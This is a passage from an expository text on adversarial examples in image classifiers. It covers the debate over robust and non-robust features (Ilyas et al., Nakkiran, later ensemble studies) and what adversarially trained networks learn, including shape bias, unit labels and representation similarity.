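The bird-head unit that Dong and colleagues examined responded to something in attacked images that was too faint for people to see. Such patterns could be accidents of one network's weights or real signs of a bird that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many are real signs. When they trained new networks on adversarial examples with the attacker's labels, the networks classified ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance.

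### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and consider two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho$$

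It is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the attacker can push the second average below zero, so the feature points to the wrong class.

Suppose a dataset of cats (+1) and dogs (−1) has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, for each image, and an attacker can move an image by a total distance of 0.3.

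| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average for cats | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average for dogs | −1 | −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 1 | 0.1 |
| Usefulness after rescaling | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.49 | −1.41 |

The two measurements are equally useful, but only x₁ is robust. The most accurate classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂. It gets 92% of images right, compared with 84% for x₁ alone, so ordinary training favours using x₂. But using x₂ also makes the classifier less robust, since a change of 0.20 is enough to bring an average cat to the boundary between the classes.

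Ilyas and colleagues analysed this kind of dataset, with two normally distributed classes. They proved that, for small attacks and in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, adversarial training leaves the estimated averages alone and replaces the variances Σ with larger ones:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

The constant λ shrinks as the attacker's limit grows. With λ = 10, the variances in the example rise from 1 and 0.01 to 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights fall from 1 and 10 to 0.84 and 0.73. An attacker now has to move the average cat by 0.82, and accuracy on unaltered images is 86%. In this model, adversarial training reduces the weight on the non-robust feature but doesn't remove it. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, proved a related result for a network trained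 by gradient descent on data with a particular structure, where standard training mainly learned the non-robust feature, while adversarial training strengthened the robust feature and suppressed the non-robust one.

### Building the altered training sets

Photographs don't come with a list of their features, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. They built a "robust" version of CIFAR-10 as follows:

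1. Adversarially train a network, and let g(x) be its representation of image x in the last layer before the class scores.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image x₀ at random.
3. Adjust the pixels of x₀ for 1,000 steps to make its representation match that of x, minimising ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂.
4. Store the result, x_r, with the label y.

Starting from a random image, x₀, is meant to make unwanted features useless for predicting the label y. Any pattern that the robust network ignores should stay as it was in x₀, which has no connection to y. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a standard network's representation. The resulting images still look mostly like x₀, so they appear mislabelled to a person.

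The two sets with the attacker's labels are simpler to make:

1. Choose a target class t for each image. In one set t is random, and in the other it is the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so that every bird becomes a "cat" and every cat a "deer".
2. Run 100 steps of PGD against a standard network to make it classify the image as t.
3. Store the altered image with the label t.

Here the Euclidean length of the whole change is limited to 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 brightness values in a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 2.3/255.

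Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images. The first table compares the sets made by matching representations:

| Training | Natural images | Attacks of size 0.25 | Attacks of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, "robust" set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
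| Standard, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the standard way gained some resistance to adversarial attacks from the choice of training images alone, though much less than adversarial training gives.

The second table gives accuracy on natural images after training on the attacker's labels. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects.

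| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacker's labels, random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacker's labels, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

### Why wrong labels can teach the right classes

In the next-class set, every image labelled "cat" is a picture of a bird that the attack altered faintly so that the first network classified it as "cat". A new network can fit these labels by associating either bird shapes or the faint alterations with "cat". Given an ordinary photograph of a cat, a network that relied on shapes would predict "deer", the label on every cat in the training set, while one that relied on the alterations would predict "cat" if real cats have the same faint patterns. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the new network predicted the true class 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2% of the time.

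The example of invented cats and dogs shows how this can happen even when every label is wrong. The attack moves the average dog from (−1, −0.1) to (−0.97, 0.20), and the altered dog is labelled "cat". Among images labelled "cat", x₁ averages about one standard deviation below zero, and x₂ averages two above. The best classifier for this training set therefore relies mostly on x₂ and classifies 68% of unaltered images correctly.

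Ilyas and colleagues also built both sets by attacking a robust network, on which small changes have little effect. Training on the next-class version gave 5.8% accuracy on true labels and 65.5% on shifted ones, so the new network had learned to match visible shapes to the shifted labels. The random-label version gave 25.2% accuracy, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Small changes can evidently carry some robust features of the target class, and these may account for part of the 63.3% in the main experiment. The main experiment's next-class result of 43.7% is lower but more convincing, because the visible content of each image in that set consistently corresponds to a wrong label.

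A theory by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, supports this explanation. The attack follows the network's gradient, which depends on weights learned from the training images, so information about the classes can pass into the perturbations. They analysed a network with one hidden layer, trained on images that are all at right angles to one another as vectors. They showed that even changes to a few pixels hold enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise, and that the new network's decision boundary matches the one learned from ordinary samples outside certain regions. Real photographs are far from meeting the right-angle condition. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, by the same researchers, drops that condition but still assumes two classes, a single hidden layer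 and a frozen output layer.

### What a nameable explanation can leave out

The standard classifier gives the average invented cat a score of 2, with 1 × 1 coming from x₁ and 10 × 0.1 from x₂. If x₁ were the shape of the ears and x₂ a faint pattern with no name, an explanation that mentioned only the ears would be easy to understand but would leave out half of the score.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network depends on non-robust features, an explanation of it can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Some methods produce tidier explanations by assuming what an explanation should look like, but those assumptions can hide patterns that the network relies on. Network Dissection can also miss such patterns, because Broden, its dataset of labelled concepts, has no label for a pattern that is typical of birds but invisible to people.

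The experiments show that non-robust patterns are enough to classify many photographs, but they don't measure what share of a standard network's score for a given photograph comes from those patterns. They also don't locate the patterns within the network. A unit could respond to both a visible bird's head and a faint pattern that accompanies it, in which case the label "bird head" would be incomplete rather than simply wrong.

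### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The online journal Distill published responses to the paper in Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. One response, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that a network can learn from wrong labels without the perturbations. The attacker's labels are the first network's outputs, so a second network might be copying the first. Ilyas and colleagues replied that networks of other designs learn from the same data, which rules out copying weights. In their view, a new network can copy only the first one's features, and those features wouldn't help it if they weren't useful.

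Better evidence on this point comes from a response that was meant as a criticism. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that fool one network f and almost no others. He trained ten further networks f₁ to f₁₀ of the same design from different random starting weights, then searched for a small change that minimised

$$L(f, x, y_{target}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

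The first term pushes f toward the target class, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with ordinary PGD and with his own attack. The limits on the perturbation were 8/255 per value and 2.5 in total length.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a fresh network | Accuracy after training, true class | Accuracy after training, next class |
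|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, per-value limit | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, per-value limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, total limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, total limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The labels in Nakkiran's sets match f's predictions as closely as those in the PGD sets do, but a new network trained on Nakkiran's sets learns nothing about the true classes. Matching f's predictions is therefore not enough for a new network to learn the true classes, which weakens the copying objection. The results also show that an attack can succeed without using patterns that other networks share.

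The first row of the table shows that under Nakkiran's per-value PGD attack, the shape rule did better than the faint patterns, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Ilyas and colleagues had stressed the opposite, that their network relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible shapes. Which of the two a network relies on more evidently depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also found vulnerability in a dataset that seems to have no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are flipped. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the flipped ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so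 the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

He also objects to the definition, because for any robust feature one can invent a non-robust feature that takes the same values on every natural image and differs only on altered ones. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under the formulas above, and finding them reveals nothing specific to photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits similar artificial cases. The training experiments are harder to dismiss, because a new network wouldn't learn to classify natural images from a feature that merely duplicates a visible one on those images.

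In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs and say they never claimed otherwise. They also use Nakkiran's result as support. In their original paper, they trained five network designs on the next-class set, and transfer attacks most often fooled the designs that learned it best. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they hardly transfer and networks trained on them learn almost nothing.

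Nakkiran also pointed out that the next-class experiment can be reversed by altering every training image toward the next class but keeping its correct label. The new network should then learn to label frogs as "dog", because all the training images labelled "dog" contain faint frog patterns. By symmetry, it should give 43.7% of test images the label of the previous class. Adversarial training differs because it recomputes the attack at every step, so when the network starts to rely on a pattern, the attack changes that pattern next.

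### Networks trained without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that a real feature should be useful for more than predicting labels. They built "robust" and "non-robust" versions of CIFAR-10 by matching representations, as Ilyas and colleagues had, and trained networks on them with four methods. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels and trained a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image as a pair, to fill in hidden parts of an image, or to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with natural images.

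Robust features did well across all four methods, with a lowest ratio of 0.791. Non-robust features worked well for training with labels, but their lowest ratio was 0.307. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and are not really useful.

But their method makes a low score likely. An image in the non-robust set mostly shows its random starting image, while its label comes from a different image. A network that learns to fill in missing parts will represent the large visible object, which is unrelated to the label, and gains little from representing the faint pattern that is related to it. Training with labels singles out that pattern. The low score therefore shows that label-free methods miss the patterns when something more prominent is present, which is compatible with the patterns predicting the class.

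Their transfer experiments avoid this problem because the networks were trained on natural images. Attacks on a network trained with labels transferred well to other architectures trained with labels, but poorly to networks trained by the other methods, even those with the same architecture. This supports the narrower claim that the invisible patterns a network relies on depend on its training objective. A list of these patterns for one network may therefore be a poor guide to another network trained on the same photographs with a different objective.

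Li and colleagues also tested the "robust" set with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is more reliable than PGD alone. When the attacks could change each input value by at most 4/255, a network trained on the set with labels was 12.4% accurate, and the worst of the four training methods gave 0.23%. They took this as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust.

### Sorting attacks with an ensemble

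If some adversarial examples use patterns in the data and others use faults of one network, it should be possible to tell them apart. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, do this with an ensemble of four networks that share the attacked network's design and training procedure but start from different random weights. They average the ensemble's class probabilities, written f̃, for the original and the altered image, and compute

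$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x_{src}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\right)}{d(y_{src}, y_{adv})}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The denominator is the average distance between a natural image from the original class and one from the target class. If ordinary birds and cats are 0.8 apart on average, an altered bird whose distance from its original is 0.76 scores 0.95. The ensemble's predictions have changed about as much as they would if a cat had replaced the bird. An altered bird at distance 0.02 scores 0.025. Crawford and colleagues call this an adversarial bug because it fools one network but barely affects the other four.

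They checked the measure in two ways. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 training experiments, networks trained on examples from ordinary attacks reached 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with next-class labels. Networks trained on non-transferring examples made by Nakkiran's method reached 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give.

For the second check, they flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the adversarial images. The attacked network had been trained with the same random alterations, so any pattern it had learned from the data should survive them.

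| Altered images | Keep the target label | Return to the source label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Non-transferring | 3.9% | 85.7% |

Nearly all ordinary attacks still work after the image is shifted or rotated slightly, while most attacks that don't transfer depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. This clear difference can be seen without training a second network. However, the comparison let attacks change each pixel value by up to 16/255, a generous limit, and the mix is different for smaller attacks.

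Crawford and colleagues measured this mix for successful attacks on ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage with a score below 0.10, meaning likely bugs:

| Limit per value | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training | Standard training on the "robust" set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – | 40.3% |
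| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% | 30.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% | 9.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% | – |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% | – |

Against the standard network, the weakest attacks mostly exploited bugs, while stronger ones almost always used shared patterns. Both sides in 2019 were therefore describing real effects, and which one a researcher sees depends largely on the size of the attack.

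Crawford and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training protects against bugs. The evidence on CIFAR-10 is mixed. At 5/255, few attacks on the adversarially trained network succeed, so although likely bugs account for 42.8% of those successes, they make up at most 9% of all test images, compared with about 14% for the standard network. At 8/255 the order reverses, with up to 14% for the adversarially trained network and 0.2% for the standard one. These percentages reflect only the weakness each attack used, so a network can have many bugs that never show up because shared patterns were easier to exploit. The evidence is stronger on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where likely bugs at 5/255 make up at most 2.5% of test images with adversarial training and about 18% without it.

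Sharpness-aware training shows more clearly that a network can lose many of its bugs while its features stay just as fragile. This method minimises the worst loss that a small change to the weights, rather than to the image, can cause. It greatly reduced the share of bugs but left the shared patterns as easy to manipulate as before. On CIFAR-10, the average total change needed to alter these patterns was 0.38 for both standard and sharpness-aware training, and 1.61, about four times as much, for adversarial training.

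"Shared" here means shared by networks of the same design, trained the same way on the same images. Any systematic fault in that design will appear in all of them, and the measure will count it as a property of the data. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of example probably form a continuum, and that the measure may fail for designs whose training runs differ a lot. The measure also doesn't explain how networks store the fragile patterns. In another account, much of the vulnerability comes from superposition, the overlap that results when a layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

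### Why the "robust" images lose their robustness

When Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the "robust" set, standard training on it gave 42.2% accuracy against attacks of 3/255 per value, but only 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network scored 83.2% and 61.6%, respectively. The 2.0% result contradicts the 2019 result less than it seems to, because a change of 8/255 in every value has a total length of 1.74, about seven times the attack size at which Ilyas and colleagues measured 48.2%.

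The gap still needs explaining, because the set was supposed to contain only features that a robust network uses. Bugs could contribute, since standard training does nothing to remove them, but Crawford and colleagues found that fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks on this network at 8/255 were likely bugs. Most of the others changed patterns that the ensemble also responded to, so the network had learned non-robust features from the "robust" images.

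To check this, Crawford and colleagues used the new network's representation to build another set of images by the same matching procedure. If the network had inherited robust features, the images should have come to resemble the ones they were matched to. Instead, they still looked like their random starting images, as they do when the representation comes from a standard network. The researchers judged this by eye, but the result agrees with the ensemble scores.

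Their explanation is that a robust feature can be built from many useful non-robust ones. A robust network may recognise a cat's ear by combining many faint cues, and an image made to match its representation will then contain those cues. Ordinary training on that image can pick out a few of the cues and ignore the rest, which produces a feature that a small change can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues had attributed the vulnerability mainly to the dataset, but under this explanation the same images can support robust or fragile features, depending on how a network combines the cues.

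## What image classifiers learn when trained to resist perturbations

Comparisons from 2019 to 2022 of standard and robust networks trained on the same photographs led researchers to think that robust networks learn features closer to the ones people use. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports only part of this view.

### Recovering an image from its representation

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet and repeated their main tests on full ImageNet. The attacks used in training were limited in Euclidean length. The researchers tested how much of each image they could recover from its representation in the last layer before the class scores.

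They adjusted the pixels of a source image until its representation was as close as possible to that of an unrelated target image, the same procedure Ilyas and colleagues had used to build training sets. With the standard network, the resulting image had nearly the same representation as the target but still looked like the source. With the robust network, it looked like the target in its main features, regardless of the source image. This also worked for photographs of classes that were not in the training data and for structured random patterns.

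The invented cats and dogs from the previous section show how this can happen. Here x₁ stands for the shape of the ears, x₂ stands for a faint pattern, and the classifier's score serves as the representation. The standard classifier has weights of 1 and 10. Starting from the average dog, (−1, −0.1), gradient descent reaches the average cat's score at (−0.96, 0.30), with the ears almost unchanged. The robust classifier has weights of 0.84 and 0.73, and gradient descent from the same dog reaches the average cat's score at (0.24, 0.98), after a change about four times as large. This moves the ears to the cats' side, although the result is not an average cat.

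Adversarial training keeps a robust network's representation from moving far when an image changes slightly. To test whether this resistance extends to larger changes, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far an image could move from a source image and measured how close its representation could get to a target image's. The robust network's representation stayed well short of the target's until the limit was far larger than the attacks used in training, so the resistance extends well beyond the small changes in the training data. Even under tight limits, some of the target's visible features began to appear in the image.

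Engstrom and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye. Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, used a third network to measure the distance between the original and recovered images, and concluded that the robust network's features were closer to the real ones. The study was small, with one pair of networks for each of two datasets. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in a better study, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found the same basic contrast in VGG-16 and DenseNet-161. When they recovered a photograph of a fish from robust networks, the fins and skin texture appeared but the dark background did not, which suggests that the networks had mostly ignored the background.

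### Maximising a single component

The same kind of search can show what one component of the representation responds to. Starting from an image x₀, which may be a photograph or random noise, it looks for the change δ that maximises component i:

$$\max_\delta \; R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

Engstrom and colleagues easily found images that strongly activated a component of the standard network, but these images looked like the starting image or contained patterns the researchers could not identify. In the robust network, each component produced a recognisable pattern that stayed the same across starting images. The researchers could also add a pattern such as "stripes" or "red limbs" to a photograph by stopping the search as soon as the chosen component exceeded all the others.

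To check whether the search had created the patterns, Engstrom and colleagues looked at the natural photographs that most activated the components, and found the same patterns there. They showed three of these photographs for each of two randomly chosen components. This is weak evidence, and researchers have already drawn wrong conclusions about standard networks from such images. Engstrom and colleagues also did not count how many of the components were recognisable.

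### Were noisy pictures the method's fault?

Before this work, people who made such pictures usually treated the noise as a technical problem. They shifted and rotated the image at random during the search, smoothed the gradients, or restricted the search to images that looked natural. The pictures improved, but it became hard to tell how much of a picture came from the network rather than from the assumptions built into the search. Even with these aids, the last-layer units of a standard GoogLeNet had no clear meaning.

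Engstrom and colleagues used no such aids on either network, so the plain method can produce recognisable pictures. Much of the noise must therefore come from the standard network. If the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied can activate a unit, a noisy picture containing them correctly shows what activates it.

The visualization method may still explain part of the difference, because a robust network may be easier to search. Gradient descent finds one of many images that would activate a component, and which one it finds depends on how smoothly the network responds as the image changes.

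The robust pictures also depend on an assumption about what people see, but it enters during training. The attacker may make only changes that people would ignore, so the network learns to ignore them too. Engstrom and colleagues call adversarial training a "prior" for this reason. The resulting pictures describe the robust network and are not a clearer view of the standard network, which computes something else.

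### Shape and texture

Recognisable pictures do not show which visible properties a network uses to classify. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested whether networks rely on shape or texture, using images in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The images came from a 2019 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, which used them to show that standard ImageNet networks rely mostly on texture.

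Chen and colleagues compared standard and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They trained the robust versions with seven-step PGD attacks of total length up to 3. Of the 1,200 conflict images, they kept those that a network assigned to either the shape's class or the texture's class, which left between 669 and 877 per network. For each network, they then calculated the share of these that it assigned to the shape's class.

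They also destroyed shape in ordinary photographs by cutting them into square patches and shuffling the patches. They weakened or removed texture by repainting photographs in random artistic styles, reducing them to pure black and white, or keeping only the silhouette. These tests used only photographs that both networks of a pair had classified correctly before they were altered.

| Network | Accuracy, natural | Decisions by shape | Shuffled | Repainted | Black and white | Silhouette |
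|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 56.5% | 26.4% | 34.6% | 6.3% | 20.1% | 7.7% |
| AlexNet, robust | 39.8% | 65.3% | 16.9% | 9.1% | 35.3% | 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 69.8% | 25.1% | 49.7% | 13.7% | 43.5% | 10.2% |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 43.6% | 65.6% | 31.2% | 12.5% | 44.6% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 22.2% | 58.0% | 10.7% | 17.0% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 57.9% | 70.4% | 34.5% | 15.6% | 53.9% | 22.3% |

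The clearest result comes from the conflict images, where the average share of decisions based on shape rose from 24.6% in standard networks to 67.1% in robust ones, with a similar rise in all three designs. Shuffling image patches also reduced the accuracy of every robust network more than that of its standard counterpart. However, shuffling adds false edges between patches as well as removing shape, and both changes may harm a network that relies on edges.

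The results without texture are more mixed. Chen and colleagues write that robust networks did better on all three kinds of image, but in their figures the robust GoogLeNet does worse than the standard one on repainted photographs and only slightly better on black and white ones. Robust networks favor shape when it conflicts with texture, but their absolute accuracy on silhouettes, which have only shape, is low.

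Two further ResNet-50s may be exceptions to the link between robustness and shape, because they seem to resist attacks while still preferring texture. Chen and colleagues trained them on a mixture of natural and adversarial images, using a method called AdvProp. Both kept their accuracy on natural photographs, at about 77%, and classified 69.0% and 73.6% of attacked images correctly, but they went by shape only 31.8% and 36.9% of the time. However, their accuracies on attacked images are about twice the robust ResNet-50's 36.1% and come from a single seven-step attack. They would need to be confirmed with stronger attacks before anyone could rely on them much.

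### Smoother filters, simpler units

Chen and colleagues then looked inside the networks and described three "simplicity biases". One is that robust networks have smoother filters, in which neighbouring weights are similar. They measured smoothness with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights.

A smooth filter over a row of four pixels might have weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), with a total variation of 0, while a jagged one might have weights (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25), with a total variation of 1.5. If an attacker brightens one pixel by 0.1, darkens the next by 0.1, and so on along the row, the smooth filter's output doesn't change, and the jagged filter's output changes by 0.1. A smooth filter in the first layer therefore blocks fine-grained changes before later layers can amplify them.

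Averaged over convolutional layers, total variation was lower in the robust networks than in the standard ones for AlexNet (63.6 versus 110.2) and GoogLeNet (22.8 versus 36.5). For ResNet-50 it was slightly higher (20.0 versus 18.4), so robust networks aren't always smoother by this measure, although the first-layer filters of all three look smoother. Chen and colleagues also found that adding random noise to photographs made the first-layer activation maps of the standard AlexNet rougher but left those of the robust AlexNet almost unchanged.

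Another bias is in what individual units respond to, which Chen and colleagues measured by running Network Dissection on 1,152 units in AlexNet, 5,808 in GoogLeNet and 3,904 in ResNet-50. Compared with the standard AlexNet, the robust one had 117% more colour units, 7% more texture units and 28% fewer object units. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour units, 34% more texture units, 20% fewer object units and 26% fewer part units. The differences tended to be largest in the higher layers, where object units are most common.

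The objects that the robust AlexNet detected were also simpler. It had 30 fewer units for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 11 fewer for people than the standard one, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings, which Broden also counts as objects.

Many of the object detectors that Zhou, Bau and colleagues reported in standard networks are missing from robust networks. If these units were sound detectors that attacks merely disrupted, adversarial training might have been expected to keep them and make them reliable. Some of the standard units with object labels probably depended on patterns that a robust network can't safely use.

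Finally, robust units respond to slightly fewer concepts. Chen and colleagues counted the concepts with which each unit had an overlap score of at least 0.01, and the average in AlexNet fell from 26.1 to 22.4. They argue that this leaves attackers fewer inputs with which to mislead the network, but that doesn't follow, because the count uses natural images. A unit that responds to few natural concepts can still be activated by many adversarial images. Dong and colleagues found that the units with the most specific preferences on natural images were the ones whose responses to attacked images were least related to what the images showed.

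### How low-level units can add up to shape

A network can classify images by shape and still have more texture units, because the conflict images test the whole network's decision, while Network Dissection labels individual units.

A network could classify images by shape even if most of the units involved had texture labels, because a shape is an arrangement of simpler parts. For example, a unit for vertical bars responds to both a picture frame and a striped curtain, and Network Dissection might reasonably label it "striped". In the frame, this unit is active on the left and right, while a unit for horizontal bars is active at the top and bottom. A later unit that combines these four positions will respond to the frame but not the curtain. If someone cuts up the picture and shuffles the pieces, the bar units still respond, but no longer in the arrangement that the later unit detects.

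Chen and colleagues tested whether texture units contribute to shape-based decisions, though they did not trace connections like these. They switched off AlexNet's units one at a time and ran the conflict images again. A unit's shape score is the number of images that the network classified by shape before the unit was switched off and classified differently afterward. Its texture score is the same count for images first classified by texture.

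In the standard AlexNet, units with texture labels had texture scores nearly twice as high as their shape scores, on average. In the robust AlexNet, texture, colour and object units all had about equal shape and texture scores. Chen and colleagues describe the robust units as generalists. Even in the standard network, one unit labelled "spiralled" had a shape score of 18 and a texture score of 22. The photographs that activated it most included clocks and car wheels, and without it the network failed to recognise some clocks and cars that it had previously recognised by their outlines.

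Switching off one unit at a time can underestimate the importance of units that back each other up. Still, the experiment tests what a unit contributes to the decision, which its label does not show. The label "spiralled" fairly describes what the unit responds to but is a poor guide to its role in recognising clocks. Chen and colleagues suggest adding single lines and silhouettes to Broden, because a unit that responds to outlines currently gets some other label.

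Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a ResNet-50 trained without attacks, using only photographs repainted in random styles, which makes texture useless for classification. The network classified by shape 81.4% of the time and had more colour and texture units and fewer object and part units than a standard network. After further training on ordinary photographs, it classified by texture 79.7% of the time, and object and part units became more common again. The combination of shape-based decisions and low-level units therefore seems to come from making fine texture unreliable, which adversarial training also does.

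The unit counts also help interpret the pictures that Engstrom and colleagues made. A feature can be clear to people without corresponding to a whole object. "Stripes", for example, is easy to recognise, but it's the kind of low-level pattern that Chen and colleagues found more of.

### Comparing layers and networks

Two networks may store the same information in differently ordered units, so comparing them unit by unit can miss what they share. Researchers often use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. They pass the same images through both layers and record the activations in two tables, R and R′, with one row per image and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's average, they compute

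$$CKA(R, R') = \frac{\|R'^T R\|_F^2}{\|R^T R\|_F \, \|R'^T R'\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale, and 0 if their activations are uncorrelated.

*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) compared standard and robust networks layer by layer on three image datasets. The robust networks' layers were less specialised, and overfitting during adversarial training mainly affected the deeper layers. The robust networks also lacked "block structure", a long run of layers with nearly identical representations. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) had described this structure in large standard networks.

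The loss of a block of similar layers seems inconsistent with layers becoming less specialised. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) may explain this, as it attributes the blocks to a few images with unusually large activations. Suppose two one-unit layers respond to five images with (8, −1, −3, −1, −3) and (8, −1, −1, −3, −3). Their similarity, measured by CKA, is 0.91, but it falls to 0 without the first image. A block can therefore disappear because a few images have lost their influence on CKA, without the layers becoming more specialised.

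The results of later measurements also depend on the method. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports that adversarial training made a network's layers more alike under ordinary CKA. It also reports that the representation of an attacked image stayed close to that of the original, unlike in the standard networks that Dong and colleagues attacked. But *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022), which used a version of CKA that picks up small-scale structure around each image, reports that adversarial training made a network's layers differ more. The claim that robust layers are less specialised may hold only for coarse structure.

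In 2022, Haydn Jones and colleagues found that robust ImageNet networks of different designs had very similar representations, and proposed that one robust network can stand in for all the others. If so, researchers who worked out one network's features would also learn about the others.

Klabunde and colleagues tested this with CKA and three other measures. On ImageNet, representations became more alike by all four measures as the attacks used in training grew stronger. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one measure, the overlap between each image's nearest neighbours, rose significantly with robustness. The original result therefore holds for measures other than CKA, but it may well be specific to ImageNet.

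Even on ImageNet, more robust networks agreed less often on the class of a natural photograph. Their lower accuracy probably contributed, because networks that misclassify the same image can choose different wrong classes. But when Klabunde and colleagues replaced the last layer of each robust network with a newly trained one, agreement rose above that of the original networks, both standard and robust, even though the new layers made the networks less accurate. The disagreement therefore came more from how the last layer used the features than from the features themselves.

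They also took images recovered from one network's representations and showed them to another. These images keep the patterns the first network uses but few of the others that normally appear with them, so a network that relied on different patterns should fail on them. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the more robust the networks were, the more they agreed on these images. Robust networks seem to use many of the same patterns, but they don't always make the same decisions from them.

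### Are robust features more like a brain's?

Engstrom and colleagues suggested that adversarial training brings a network's features closer to human perception, because people can recognise pictures generated from those features. A stricter test is whether photographs that are easy or hard for a robust network to tell apart are also easy or hard for a brain.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, built such a test. For two classes, such as boats and cars, it works as follows:

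1. Record the responses of a network or a brain to each image, and reduce them to 25 dimensions.
2. Find the direction that best separates the two classes.
3. Place each image along this direction. One end is clearly "boat", the other clearly "car", and the middle is uncertain.
4. Do the same for a second network or brain, and correlate the positions of the images within each class.
5. Average over all pairs of classes.

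Correlating within a class matters because two observers who both separate boats from cars perfectly would have a high correlation across all the images, even if they disagreed completely about which boats look most like boats.

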